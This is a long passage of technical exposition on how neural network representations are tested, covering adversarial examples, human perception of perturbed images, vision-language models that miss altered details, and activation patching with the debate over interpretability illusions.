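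The relabelling experiment cannot distinguish an unfamiliar property of dogs from an artefact of this kind, because its training and test photographs came from the same collection. A better test would be to photograph the same animals with several cameras. A pattern that changed with the camera and not with the animal would be an artefact of photography. Artefacts that arise inside the network need a different check, such as whether the pattern is still useful under other training methods. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tried this and found that non-robust features help networks that learn from labels but are much less useful under other kinds of training, which counts against treating them as general properties of the objects. The drop in accuracy on corrupted medical images is weaker evidence, because blurring would also remove real details such as fine fur.

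Whichever account is right, the first network still answers "dog" when given the perturbed picture of a frog, which is a mistake by the labels it trained on. If the new network from the relabelling experiment gives the same answer to the same picture, it is right by its own training labels, because they called such pictures dogs. We can call its answer a mistake only by appealing to what "dog" means or to what the network's users want.

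It is harder to tell what the hidden layers represent. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes how a perturbation could activate a network's internal signal for "dog" through unrelated features. A network can store more features than it has units by letting the features' activation patterns overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. Ordinary pictures activate few features at once, so the overlap does little harm, but a perturbation can activate many features slightly. If 50 features each rise by 0.1, and each overlaps with "dog" by 0.1, the signal for "dog" rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, although each feature contributes only 0.01.

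In toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made a network easier to fool, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In a larger image classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly and could not change it. If they are right, the "dog" signal in the perturbed frog picture is a false alarm, which favours "misrepresented". But it is not obvious that a false alarm in one network could help another learn to recognise real dogs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that it can, because the perturbations contain combinations of features that are useful in ordinary pictures, but their experiments do not test this directly.

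The hidden state may also be right about one thing and wrong about another. In the camera example, a unit could correctly detect traces of a phone camera while later layers use its signal to misclassify a photographed wolf as a pet. The relabelling experiment is good evidence that networks carry information about patterns people miss, but it does not determine whether a state that responds to such a pattern means "dog", and so misrepresents the frog, or means only that the pattern is there.

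### What people notice

People may not be blind to these changes. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess a network's answers. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently classifies as familiar objects. When 200 people chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. When all 48 labels were on the screen, nearly 90% of people agreed with the network more often than chance, even when the question was simply "What is this?"

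Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object to that last figure. Two matches out of 48 were enough for a person to count as agreeing with the network, and by this measure 45% of people guessing without seeing the pictures would agree with it too. The average person chose the network's label for about 10% of the pictures, more than the 2% expected from guessing, but none of the 335 participants chose it for even half.

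Dujmović and colleagues also showed that people's agreement with the network depends on the other labels offered. One picture contained a glowing orange curve, which the network called a volcano. People can easily pick "volcano" from a random list, but find it harder when the other options are a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Over ten pictures, agreement was 50% with random alternatives and 28.5% with similar-looking ones, where chance was 25%. The network had been more than 99% confident with 1,000 labels to choose from. People seem to have used a picture's colours and rough shapes to rule out some options, which they could do without seeing the object the network named.

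People can see the pattern in a fooling image, so subtle perturbations are a better test of whether people miss what networks detect. Elsayed and colleagues reported in 2018 that perturbed photographs could fool people who viewed them briefly, a result that *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes as surprising. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues tested people who could look for as long as they liked.

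In their most informative experiment, the researchers showed 389 people two copies of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette, with one copy perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants had to choose the more cat-like picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. When the perturbation was limited to 2 brightness levels, participants' choices matched it 52% of the time. Averaged over limits from 2 to 16, the figure was about 56%. A general preference for the sharper or less distorted picture cannot explain this result, because the same pair of pictures produced different choices depending on the question.

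The effect on people is real but very small. At the smallest limit, a network that was not used to make the perturbations chose the expected picture 85.3% of the time. A forced-choice test detects the effect in people if it is repeated often enough, but, as with the matched lights, a test with few trials would usually miss it. People made few errors when they only had to name the object, even at a limit of 16, so a naming test does not detect the swap.

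This does not show that people detect everything the networks detect. Veerabadran and colleagues made their perturbations with several networks at once, so the perturbations probably reflect patterns that many systems share more than the quirks of one. In a further experiment, people preferred perturbations from networks that use self-attention, as vision transformers do, to those from convolutional networks. The preferred perturbations contained more edges, so participants may have noticed faint hints of a cat's outline rather than the patterns that most influence a classifier. The choices do show that some information about the perturbation gets through the human visual system, though it has far less influence there than in a network.

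### Pictures outside the training conditions

Perturbed pictures, cue-conflict images and noise-like metamers are all *out-of-distribution inputs*, meaning inputs unlike those the network was trained on. This raises a general objection to using them to draw conclusions about content. A network's state may have its content only under the conditions in which training shaped it, just as some theories of function tie an animal's signals to normal conditions. If so, the state's response to a strange input reveals little about what it represents when the input is familiar.

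An altimeter, for example, works out height from air pressure. If someone puts it in a sealed chamber on the ground and pumps out some of the air, the needle may climb to 3,000 metres. It would be odd to conclude that the needle never indicated height during a flight. But the test does reveal that the altimeter relies on pressure, which lets us predict when it will go wrong. A system's response to unusual inputs can therefore be good evidence about how it works, even if it is poor evidence about what the system's states mean.

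A perturbed photograph that looks just like the original to people can still be a very strange input for a network. In the network with 10,000 pixels, the perturbation changed the score by 2, while random noise of the same size typically changed it by 0.02. A change 100 times the typical size would practically never occur by chance.

The objection does weaken an argument based only on the first network's answers. If we knew only that it called a perturbed frog a dog, the perturbation might have pushed it into a state that never occurs with ordinary pictures. The relabelling experiment avoids this problem because it trains a new network on the perturbed pictures and then tests it on ordinary photographs. For this network, unlike the first, ordinary photographs are the unfamiliar input, and its success on them shows that the patterns occur there too.

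The experiment does not directly show that the first network uses these patterns when it classifies ordinary photographs. The evidence for that is that adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and that standard networks do worse on some natural photographs. The experiment also does not answer the objection about content, since someone could accept that the patterns are common in ordinary photographs and still hold that the network's state means "dog" there.

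An out-of-distribution test therefore supports some conclusions on its own and others only with further evidence. It can show that a network would fail in fog, or that it follows texture when texture and shape conflict, because these are claims about the network's behaviour on unusual inputs. To draw conclusions about ordinary inputs, or about what a state represents, researchers also need evidence that the network uses the same mechanism on both kinds of input. Crawford and colleagues' checks provide some of this evidence, because a perturbation that affects several copies of a network and still works after flipping and cropping is more likely to act on features that the network normally uses.

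### Pictures that make two models disagree

Ordinary pictures are weak tests because two accurate networks will agree on nearly all of them, even if one recognises animals and the other recognises cameras. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte search for *controversial stimuli*, pictures to which two models give clearly different answers, and then ask people what they see. Since people cannot agree with both models, every clear human answer is evidence against at least one of them.

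Suppose the aim is a picture that model A classifies as a 7 and model B as a 3. Write A(7) for the probability that model A gives to a 7 being present, and so on. The models judge each digit separately, so one picture can get a high probability for both digits or for neither. The picture's score is the smallest of four numbers:

score = min{A(7), 1 − A(3), B(3), 1 − B(7)}

If A gives 0.9 to the 7 and 0.1 to the 3, while B gives 0.8 to the 3 and 0.3 to the 7, the four numbers are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the score is the lowest of these, 0.7. The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels to raise the score. Golan and colleagues looked for scores of at least 0.75, so the search would continue here, mainly by lowering B's probability for the 7.

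Researchers who use adversarial examples usually assume that a small change to a picture does not change the correct answer. Golan and colleagues did not need this assumption, because they had people judge the finished pictures. In their first experiment, 30 people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial pictures and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. The researchers then checked how well nine models predicted the ratings.

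When both models had learned only to assign labels, the controversial pictures usually looked meaningless to people. One of these models had also trained on many pictures that were not digits, but it still labelled meaningless ones as digits, so a lack of non-digit examples in training cannot fully explain the errors. A *generative* model, which learns what pictures of each digit look like and chooses the digit that best accounts for the picture, made the best predictions. When the researchers paired it with a model that only assigned labels, people could almost always recognise the digit the generative model identified.

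The objection about training conditions is weak here, because Golan and colleagues wanted to know which model responds to unfamiliar pictures as people do, and the pictures were unfamiliar to the people too. The objection would apply if someone concluded that the losing models had never represented digits. On the ordinary digits, those models predicted people's ratings better than the generative model did.

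In a second experiment, 60 people judged small photographs of objects. Of the seven models tested, the one that best predicted their judgments had learned both how to label images and which images are likely to occur. Its advantage over adversarially trained networks came from the ordinary photographs, and the difference on the controversial ones was not significant. In both experiments, the average ratings of the other participants predicted a person's ratings better than any model did.

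## Vision–language models that miss an extra leg

The image classifiers described so far can only output a label from a fixed list. A *vision–language model* takes a picture and a question in ordinary words, so a researcher can swap one detail of the picture and ask about that detail.

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) explains that open vision–language models usually have three parts. An *image encoder* turns the picture into a list of vectors, roughly one for each patch. A *connector* converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model takes the converted vectors and the question and writes an answer. Engineers often take the encoder from CLIP, the network that learned to match pictures with captions. The full model can therefore miss a swap either because the encoder gives both pictures nearly the same vectors, or because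 the language model gives the same answer even though the vectors differ.

### Pairs that CLIP encodes alike

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for failures of the encoder. They encoded photographs from two large collections with CLIP and with DINOv2, a network that learns from pictures without captions. They measured the similarity of two encodings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They used the term *CLIP-blind pairs* for pairs of photographs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2.

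The researchers then wrote 300 easy questions about 150 such pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model received one picture at a time and scored a point only if it answered correctly for both pictures in a pair. Random guessing would score 25%. A model that gives the same answer for both pictures gets one of the two questions right but scores nothing, so a result far below 25% suggests that the model isn't detecting the swaps.

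The first version of LLaVA, an open model built on CLIP, scored 5.5%, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored more than 50 percentage points lower than people. Both LLaVA models and GPT-4V date from 2023.

Two further results suggest that the encoder causes some of these errors. When Tong and colleagues sorted the questions into nine kinds, such as orientation and counting, LLaVA-1.5 tended to do badly on the same kinds as CLIP. The correlation was above 0.7, which is only suggestive with nine data points. The researchers also trained versions of LLaVA that received vectors from both CLIP and DINOv2. The best way of combining them raised the score from 5.5% to 16.7% without making the model worse at following instructions, though it still failed on most pairs.

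Calling CLIP "blind" to the differences in these pairs is too strong. Vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still about 18 degrees apart, and a later stage could amplify the difference, as with imperfectly matched model metamers. The cosine also compares only one summary vector per picture, whereas LLaVA's language model receives at least 256 patch vectors, which may preserve details that the summary loses.

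### Five legs, four stripes

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed models altered versions of familiar things. They used an image generator to draw 91 animals and give each an extra leg, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They also made Adidas logos with four stripes, flags with an extra star, and chessboards with a missing piece. They asked the models neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

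The test covered five leading models of early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures. The table gives their average results on the main test. The "expected" answer is the one that would be right for the familiar version or, in the last row, for the surrounding pattern.

| Subject | Correct answers | Expected but wrong answers |
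|---|---|---|
| Animals' legs | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Odd cell in a patterned grid | 22.4% | 43.5% |

The models' overall average accuracy was 17%, but the illusion questions raised it, because they needed only a yes or no and half of the illusions were unaltered. Without those questions, the average is 11%. The models answered correctly for 78% of the original illusions but only 24% of the versions in which the researchers had reversed the correct answer, for example by making two circles really differ in size. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) also reports that many models keep their answer after a change to the illusion makes it false.

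The grids are different because Vo and colleagues invented the patterns, so no model could have memorised them. A cell might contain two circles where the surrounding cells suggested there would be three. Models often gave the number that fitted the surrounding cells, which suggests that an expectation formed from the picture itself can also cause the error.

People also make this mistake when they have little time to look. Of 78 volunteers, those who saw an altered animal for a fifth of a second counted its legs correctly half the time and gave the usual number 34% of the time. Those who had two seconds were right 94% of the time.

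"Four" is clearly a mistake here, because the question is about the animal in the picture, which has five legs. The models nearly always gave the usual number of legs, whereas a model that simply could not count would give a range of wrong numbers. Their answers therefore misrepresent the animal, though an internal state may still carry the right number.

### Where the fifth leg goes missing

Fu and colleagues compared the information available in an encoder's output with the full model's answers. They used four encoders, each connected to the same language model. They kept the encoders' weights frozen while training the connector, so any difference between the two results had to arise after the encoder or from how they tested the encoder.

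In one task, a picture has a dot on it and a second picture of the same scene has four dots, labelled A to D. The model has to choose the dot that marks the same point. To test the encoder alone, the researchers took the vector for the patch under the first dot and picked whichever of the four patches had the most similar vector. They also ran the full model with a blank image, to find out how well it could do without seeing anything. These are the results with DINOv2 as the encoder:

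| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point across two views | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 25% |
| Match a part across two objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 25% |
| Choose the nearer object | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 50% |
| Match an artistic style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% | 50% |

The full model did little better with the picture than without it, and sometimes worse. Similar readouts generally still worked on the vectors inside the connector and the language model, so the information was still there. Fu and colleagues then trained one part of the model at a time on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of weights each time. On most tasks, training the language model helped most.

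The comparison somewhat favours the encoder. The researchers gave its readout the dots' exact positions, while the full model had to find the dots and read the letters. For the depth task, they also trained a special decoder. Part of the gap may therefore come from trouble with the question format. The training results fit this, because the retrained language model paid more attention to the dots and letters. Either way, the language model failed to use information it had received.

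Vo and colleagues tested the same idea on legs with a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision. They trained probes to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals and tested them on 696 new pictures. The probes were right 95% of the time on the encoder's output, 91% after the connector and 89% at the language model's last layer. The full model was right 50% of the time, which is chance, and answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. The model therefore carried the information without using it, in the first section's terms.

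Vo and colleagues conclude that memorised knowledge overrides what the encoder detects, but two features of the experiment make this less certain. The image generator drew the animals and then edited some of them to add a leg, so a probe could do well by detecting traces of the editing. A good control would be four-legged animals edited in some other way. The researchers also ran the test on plain drawings of four or five rectangles, which involve no editing and no familiar number that the model could have memorised. The probes were nearly perfect, but the full model was right only 66% of the time. This confirms that the model can fail to use a difference it encodes, but memorised knowledge can't be the whole reason.

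*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports that the correct count and the model's answer are represented along largely different directions in activation space. Pushing the activations along the direction for the correct count made answers more accurate, while pushing them in random directions made answers worse. Side effects of editing the activations would not alone explain that improvement.

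Attention is a weaker clue, because a model can attend to the right place without extracting the number of things there. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found that the deeper layers of several models often attend to the relevant part of a picture even when the answer is wrong. One model in Vo and colleagues' study attended to all five rings of an altered Audi logo but answered "four".

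These results do not contradict those of Tong and colleagues, because the researchers chose different swaps. Tong and colleagues selected pairs that CLIP encodes alike, so the encoder was likely to fail. Fu and colleagues used tasks that good encoders can solve, which makes it easier to find failures later in the model. Neither study can establish which kind of failure is more common in general. When a model answers "four" to a five-legged dog, someone who sees only the answer cannot tell which kind of failure caused it.

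### Newer models

The scores from early 2025 no longer describe the best models. GPT-5, which Vo and colleagues tested later that year, averaged 31% and counted correctly for 85% of the altered chess positions but only 5% of the animals. In October 2026 the top score was 83.6%, by ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro, according to AnotherWrapper, a website that ranks models by their published results.

An average score can hide large differences between subjects, as GPT-5's results on chess and animals show. A higher score also doesn't show which part of a model has improved, because developers could raise it with a more precise encoder, a language model that relies less on the usual number, or training pictures of five-legged animals.

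### Asking again

If a model misses the extra leg, a researcher can ask a different question about the same picture. In a model with three separate parts, the encoder processes the picture without access to the question, so it produces the same vectors both times. If the model answers the second question correctly, and the question didn't give away the answer, the encoder must have passed on the difference the first time too, and the failure occurred in a later part of the model.

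Simple instructions barely improved the accuracy of models from early 2025. Telling them to rely only on what was visible raised their average accuracy by two percentage points, and asking them to check their answer raised it by three. Asking them to locate each leg before counting raised accuracy on the animals by less than one point. The language models may have ignored the legs under every prompt, so these failures don't show that the encoders failed to represent them.

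Stronger help had more effect. Vo and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 one normal and one five-legged animal with correct labels, and its accuracy on the altered animals rose from 10% to 25%. With more emphatic labels and a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs, accuracy reached 61%. But the hint partly reveals the answer, because a model that recognises a dog, knows that dogs have four legs and has just seen a five-legged example could guess "five" without counting. To rule this out, the researchers would have to give the same hint before showing normal dogs and check whether the model still answered "four".

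With the same hint, the share of o4-mini's answers that gave the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%. The model had mostly replaced the usual number with another wrong one.

Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, changed the wording without hinting at the answer. Models looked at finished board games and named the winner, under either the normal rule or a reversed one, in which, for example, three in a row loses. On the same boards, average accuracy was 67% with the normal rule and 53% with the reversed one. When Alam replaced "winner" and "loser" with the made-up words "KAP" and "POM", accuracy was 65% and 63%, respectively. The models had evidently received enough information about the boards to do better under the reversed rule, but the familiar words lowered their accuracy. The drop under the reversed rule also occurred when Alam typed out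 the boards as text, so it does not depend on vision.

### Changing the picture

Zooming in is a different kind of test because it gives the encoder new pixels. If a model counts five legs in an enlarged crop, the extra leg was visible in the original picture, but the encoder may still have missed it there. Shrinking a picture can also help, since it too changes the encoder's input. *SemVink* (2025) reports that models could identify hidden content in shrunken pictures they had missed at full size, apparently because the larger versions contained too much distracting detail.

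Vo and colleagues cropped the animal pictures to the legs and removed the backgrounds from the others. Average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, while the share of expected but wrong answers fell from 76% to 35%. Correct answers therefore replaced only about half of the expected answers that disappeared.

They also tested o4-mini in ChatGPT, where it could crop and enlarge pictures. It used these tools on 30% of the questions and answered 52% of those correctly, compared with 25% overall. But the model chose when to use the tools, and may have used them on easier questions. On animals, it was right only 8% of the time even with the tools. Molmo-72B, an open model trained to point at the things it counts, gave the correct answer for 90% of the altered animals when it pointed. This shows that the legs are easy enough to find, but not what o4-mini's encoder registered.

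Tools for marking objects also have mixed results in later models. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) found that such tools let one mid-range model count fifty dots exactly instead of guessing. Most other models did no better with the tools, or did worse.

### Both pictures at once

Vo and colleagues showed models a normal animal beside its altered version and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. The models answered "no" only 12% of the time. The researchers compare this with the 50% expected from guessing and conclude that the models could not detect the change. But "no" was correct for every pair, so a model with a strong tendency to answer "yes" would score badly even if it could sometimes tell the animals apart. We also need to know how often the models answer "no" when the numbers are equal. If that also happens 12% of the time, the answers carry no information about the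 legs, but if it almost never happens, the models are detecting some of the changes.

In another of their experiments, models saw one picture at a time and answered questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" They correctly answered "yes" for all normal pictures and "no" for 25% of altered ones, averaged over all seven subjects. Vo and colleagues take this to confirm that models cannot distinguish the two versions, but the answers changed for a quarter of the altered pictures.

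A proper forced-choice test would show both pictures in random order and ask which animal has five legs, so a general preference for "four" or "the same" could not decide the answer. If a model detected a quarter of the changes and guessed on the rest, it would choose correctly in 25% + 75%/2 = 62.5% of trials, which a few hundred trials would easily distinguish from chance. It might do better if it often registers the extra leg, but too weakly to change its usual answer.

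Tong and colleagues gave CLIP itself a test of this kind. It had to match two pictures to two short descriptions, and scored only if it matched both correctly. The original CLIP correctly matched 19% of the pairs, no better than the 25% expected from guessing separately for each description, and the best of the newer versions matched 39%. So even a forced choice failed to reveal most of the differences. But the match also depends on how CLIP encodes the descriptions. If it gives "a dog facing left" and "a dog facing right" nearly the same vector, it will fail the test even if it clearly encodes which way the dog in each picture faces.

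## Swapping activations inside the network

When a model answers "four" for a five-legged dog, neither the answer nor a successful probe shows whether later layers use the information about the extra leg. A researcher with access to the network can test this by swapping activations instead of pictures. This is an *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching, and it has four steps:

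1. State a hypothesis about what some of the activations encode and how later layers use them.
2. Run the network on two inputs, a *base* and a *source*, and record the activations.
3. Run the base again, but overwrite the chosen activations with those from the source, and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Compare the output with what the hypothesis predicts for that pair.

The researcher repeats this with many pairs. The share of pairs for which the output matches the prediction is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

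In this example, the toy network has a shape unit *s*, a texture unit *t*, and two outputs. One output uses *t* to classify the texture as "striped" or "dotted", and the other uses *s* to classify the shape as "circle" or "square". The base input is a striped circle, and the source input is a dotted square.

| Copied from the source | Hidden state (*s*, *t*) | Texture answer | Shape answer |
|---|---|---|---|
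| Nothing | (1, 1) | striped | circle |
| *t* | (1, 0) | dotted | circle |
| *s* | (0, 1) | striped | square |
| Both | (0, 0) | dotted | square |

A probe can read shape from *s* perfectly, but copying *s* has no effect on the texture answer. The swaps show that the network uses *s* for the shape answer and *t* for the texture answer. An interchange intervention is therefore another way to test Harding's use criterion separately for each output.

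Swapping activations can also reveal that a network uses a unit when no swap of pictures would detect it. In the second toy network, a unit *u* is on when exactly one of "circle" and "striped" is true, and the output is "striped" when *u* and *s* differ. If the researcher runs the network on a striped circle and copies only *s* from a square, *u* does not change, and the answer switches to "dotted". This shows that the network uses *s*. But *s* responds to shape and the answer is about texture, so a changed answer does not by itself reveal what a unit encodes. The method therefore starts with a hypothesis that predicts particular outputs.

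### Causal abstraction

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned the swap into a test of whether a network follows a given algorithm. They credit the swap itself to a 2020 paper. In their example, a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y at some location L₁, stores z at another location L₂, and then adds the two.

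Let the base be (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and the source (4, 5, 6). If L₁ holds x + y, copying its activations from the source should change the output to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If L₁ held only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. The digits 0 to 9 give 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source. If the network gives the predicted result for every pair, at both locations, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning that a change to one of the algorithm's variables always has the same effect as the matching change to the network's activations.

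A probe might also recover z from L₁. But if copying L₁ from the source never makes the answer reflect the source's z, the later layers do not get z from L₁.

In practice, researchers have to search for L₁. Geiger and colleagues did this for two language models that judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. One was built on BERT, a transformer pretrained on text, and was right 88% of the time. The other, a simpler recurrent network, was right 46% of the time. The swaps showed that the BERT model partly followed an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase, and that the recurrent network did not.

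### Swaps in vision models

Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023), in *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, ran a vision experiment with precise predictions, using small square boards of numbered symbols instead of photographs. Each board had a uniform background and one or more objects, each a fixed arrangement of symbols. A symbol could belong to several objects. The researchers hid some of the symbols and trained a small transformer to fill them in, without telling it which objects were present.

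The researchers made two boards with the same layout, one with object A and one with object B, and hid one symbol in the same position on each. The network had 64 activations for the hidden symbol. The researchers used a probe to rank these by how well they distinguished A from B, then swapped the highest-ranked ones between the two runs. In two examples they describe in detail, swapping the top 10 to 20 activations was enough to make the network fill in the other object's symbol. With activations chosen at random, it took about 40.

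The copied activations might have carried the missing symbol itself instead of the object's identity. To rule this out, Ferry and colleagues averaged the activations for many symbols from object B and copied the average, which no longer identified any one symbol. The effect weakened only slightly. This is good evidence that the network uses information about which object is present to work out what is missing, at least in a world of 20 visible symbols.

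Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, applied the method to a full vision–language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose language model has 28 layers. They made pairs of images that differed in one respect:

- two different words on blank backgrounds
- scenes with different numbers of an object
- the same object in different places
- a photograph of an object and a blank canvas

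The researchers replaced the activations for one image with those for the other, one layer at a time, left the question's activations alone, and recorded how often the answer changed. When the task was recognising an object, swaps changed the answer mainly in the first third of the layers. For reading, counting and locating, they did so in the first two thirds. After those layers, the model has presumably moved the information it uses from the image's activations to the text's.

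For reading and counting, any different answer counted as a change, even if it did not match the other image, so a damaged state could also produce a change. Locating had a stricter criterion, because the model had to put its box where the object was in the other image. Applying the same method and the stricter criterion to images of normal and five-legged dogs could show whether the language model ever uses information about the extra leg.

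In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) describe a "replacement test" that takes the new values from another network instead of another input. They first approximate the activations of a layer in one network, for each piece of a photograph, as a weighted sum of ten fixed patterns, which they call concepts. One concept in a ResNet-50, for example, responded to hands lifting barbells. They then predict one concept's weights from the activations of a second network that sees the same pictures, replace the real weights with the predicted ones, and check whether the first network's answer changes. As a control, they do the same with weights predicted from the first network's own activations.

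The replacement changed the first network's activations more when the second network's activations predicted a concept less accurately. It also changed the first network's answers if the concept was important for the classification, but otherwise hardly affected them. Two networks can therefore differ in what they encode without this affecting their answers. The test doesn't show how the network uses a concept's weights, because it never sets them to their values for a different picture.

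In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for separate parts of vision models' activations that encode an image's content and style. They used 100 scenes, each rendered in 100 artistic styles. In the vision transformer Swin-Base, they could not separate content from style by sorting the units into groups, but they could by learning a linear transformation of the activations into new coordinates, with each unit contributing to several. An image's nearest neighbours shared its style 16.1 times as often in the style coordinates as in the content coordinates, and shared its content 5.3 times as often in the content coordinates as in the style coordinates. The study did not swap any activations, so these results are not evidence that the network uses the separated information.

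When the researchers shuffled the labels before learning the transformation, both ratios fell to about 1, so the separation reflects real structure in the activations. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet removed the content coordinates to check whether the network stops recognising objects while still judging textures correctly.

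They did run such a test on small recurrent networks, which received noisy evidence about motion and colour and a cue indicating which to report. One direction in the activations predicted the strength of the motion well, and another did the same for colour, but removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing a learned 15-dimensional subspace for motion reduced accuracy on motion by about 39% and changed accuracy on colour by less than 4%. Good separation in Swin-Base therefore doesn't guarantee that the network depends on the coordinates the researchers found.

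### States the network never reaches

Copying part of a state can produce a combination of activations that no picture would cause. Suppose the toy network has only been given pictures of striped circles and dotted squares. Its natural states are then (1, 1) and (0, 0), but copying *t* alone produces (1, 0). In Li and colleagues' experiment, the resulting state combines activations for one image with activations for the question that already contain information about the other image. The later layers may process such a mixture in a way they never process ordinary inputs.

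Researchers can avoid creating an unnatural state by copying every activation in a layer, because the later layers then repeat the source run. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) confirm in *Whose Effect Is It?* that this has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. But such a swap doesn't show which activations mattered. Swapping fewer activations can reveal more about this, but it is also more likely to create an unnatural state.

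A better defence is to predict a specific output, which is unlikely to appear by accident. If Ferry and colleagues had merely damaged the state, the network would probably not have filled in exactly the symbol that belonged to the other object. But a swap can still produce the right output through a process the network does not normally use.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that takes in a number x and outputs the same number. It has three hidden units, whose activations are (x, 0, x), and its output is

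output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃

The signal passes through *h*₃. Unit *h*₁ also carries x but is disconnected from the output. Unit *h*₂ could affect the output but is dormant because it is always 0.

Researchers often swap a *direction*, a weighted combination of units, because networks tend to spread a feature over many units. Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, with hidden states (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A researcher copies the source's value into the base along the direction that weights *h*₁ and *h*₂ equally. This raises the sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ from 1 to 5. The swap changes the state only along this direction, so *h*₁ and *h*₂ each rise by 2. The state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

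The output is the same as if *h*₁ and *h*₂ carried the signal, although the network never uses them to pass it on. The swap takes the difference between 1 and 5 from the disconnected unit, *h*₁, and uses it to activate the dormant unit, *h*₂. Copying both units in full would not have changed the output, because *h*₂ is 0 in both runs.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model, when it completed sentences such as "Mary and John met, and John handed a drink to". The model predicts "Mary" partly by tracking whether the repeated name, John, came first or second. The researchers looked for this information with *distributed alignment search*, which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which swapping activations gives the predicted output. They searched in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and in the *residual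 stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

Each swap is scored by how much it reduces the model's preference for the right name. A score of 100% means the preference is gone, and above 100% the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What the researchers copied | Loss of preference | Answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% | 0.0% |
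| The learned direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction learned in the layer had a large effect, although copying the whole layer had almost none. Most of the direction's effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of it that cannot reach the output. In the residual stream, the learned direction's effect survived the same test. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the model really uses the residual stream direction and that the layer direction is an illusion.

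Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that removing the disconnected part is a bad test. They apply it to *h*₃, the unit in the three-unit network that everyone agrees carries the signal. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a part that cannot affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, swapping along the remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, rather than to 5, so *h*₃ would count as an illusion too.

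That result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. If we rescale the remainder to that length, the output is 5 and *h*₃ passes, but so does the suspect combination of *h*₁ and *h*₂, because only one direction in this small layer affects the output and both remainders lie along it. The three-unit network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels "dormant" and "disconnected" are artificial in this network, since one can redescribe the hidden layer so that the suspect direction becomes the faithful one.

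Wu and colleagues also object that the effect is small. The model completes the sentences correctly 91.6% of the time, but the swap in the layer changed only 4.2% of answers. They interpret this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several components often share a task, so a direction that removes half of the preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

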